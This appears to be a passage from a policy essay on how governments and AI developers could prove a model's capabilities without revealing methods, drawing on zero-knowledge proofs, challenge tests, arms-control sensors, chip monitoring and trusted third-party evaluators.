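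Pistillo and Stix propose exchanges between national safety institutes, but only if the recipient can protect the information. American officials who fear Chinese theft would probably not accept that China met this condition. *Coordinated Disclosure* mentions another model, the annual reports that countries submit under the Biological Weapons Convention. These reports can build some confidence, but the convention has no inspections to verify them. By early December, Washington and Beijing had not publicly reported using even the incident channel, so any version that covered capabilities was still only an idea.

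### Proof without the method

Many of these schemes would work better if a developer could prove what its model can do without explaining how. The hashes Anthropic published for unpatched flaws do only part of this, because outsiders can't yet use them to confirm that the flaws are real.

A test chosen by the recipient can prove more. For example, an official who doubts that a company can break RSA encryption could multiply two large secret primes and send the company the result. If the company returned the primes, the official could check them with a single multiplication, without learning how the company found them. The developers that warned the NSA in 2026 could not have given this proof for full-strength keys, because they had not broken any.

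Zero-knowledge proofs let someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. Researchers have used them to prove that older versions of widely used programs contained flaws, without showing how to exploit those flaws. Such a proof could persuade a software maker to take a report seriously, but it would not show that an AI model had found the flaw by itself, or how many others the model could find.

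Coe and Vaynman describe a sensor that American negotiators devised in the 1980s to identify banned missiles leaving a Soviet factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. The sensor made inspections acceptable to both sides and helped produce the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For AI, Barnett discusses equipment that could detect whether chips were training a model or only running one, but a government would have to trust that its rival had not tampered with the equipment.

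An independent monitor could see everything and report only whether a developer had kept its promise. Both sides would have to trust the monitor. Iraq had good reason not to trust United Nations inspectors, since the CIA had penetrated their teams. METR's work inside Anthropic shows that a company may give this kind of access to an evaluator it trusts. A Chinese government that suspects American AI companies of sharing data with Washington would probably want a monitor from outside the United States.
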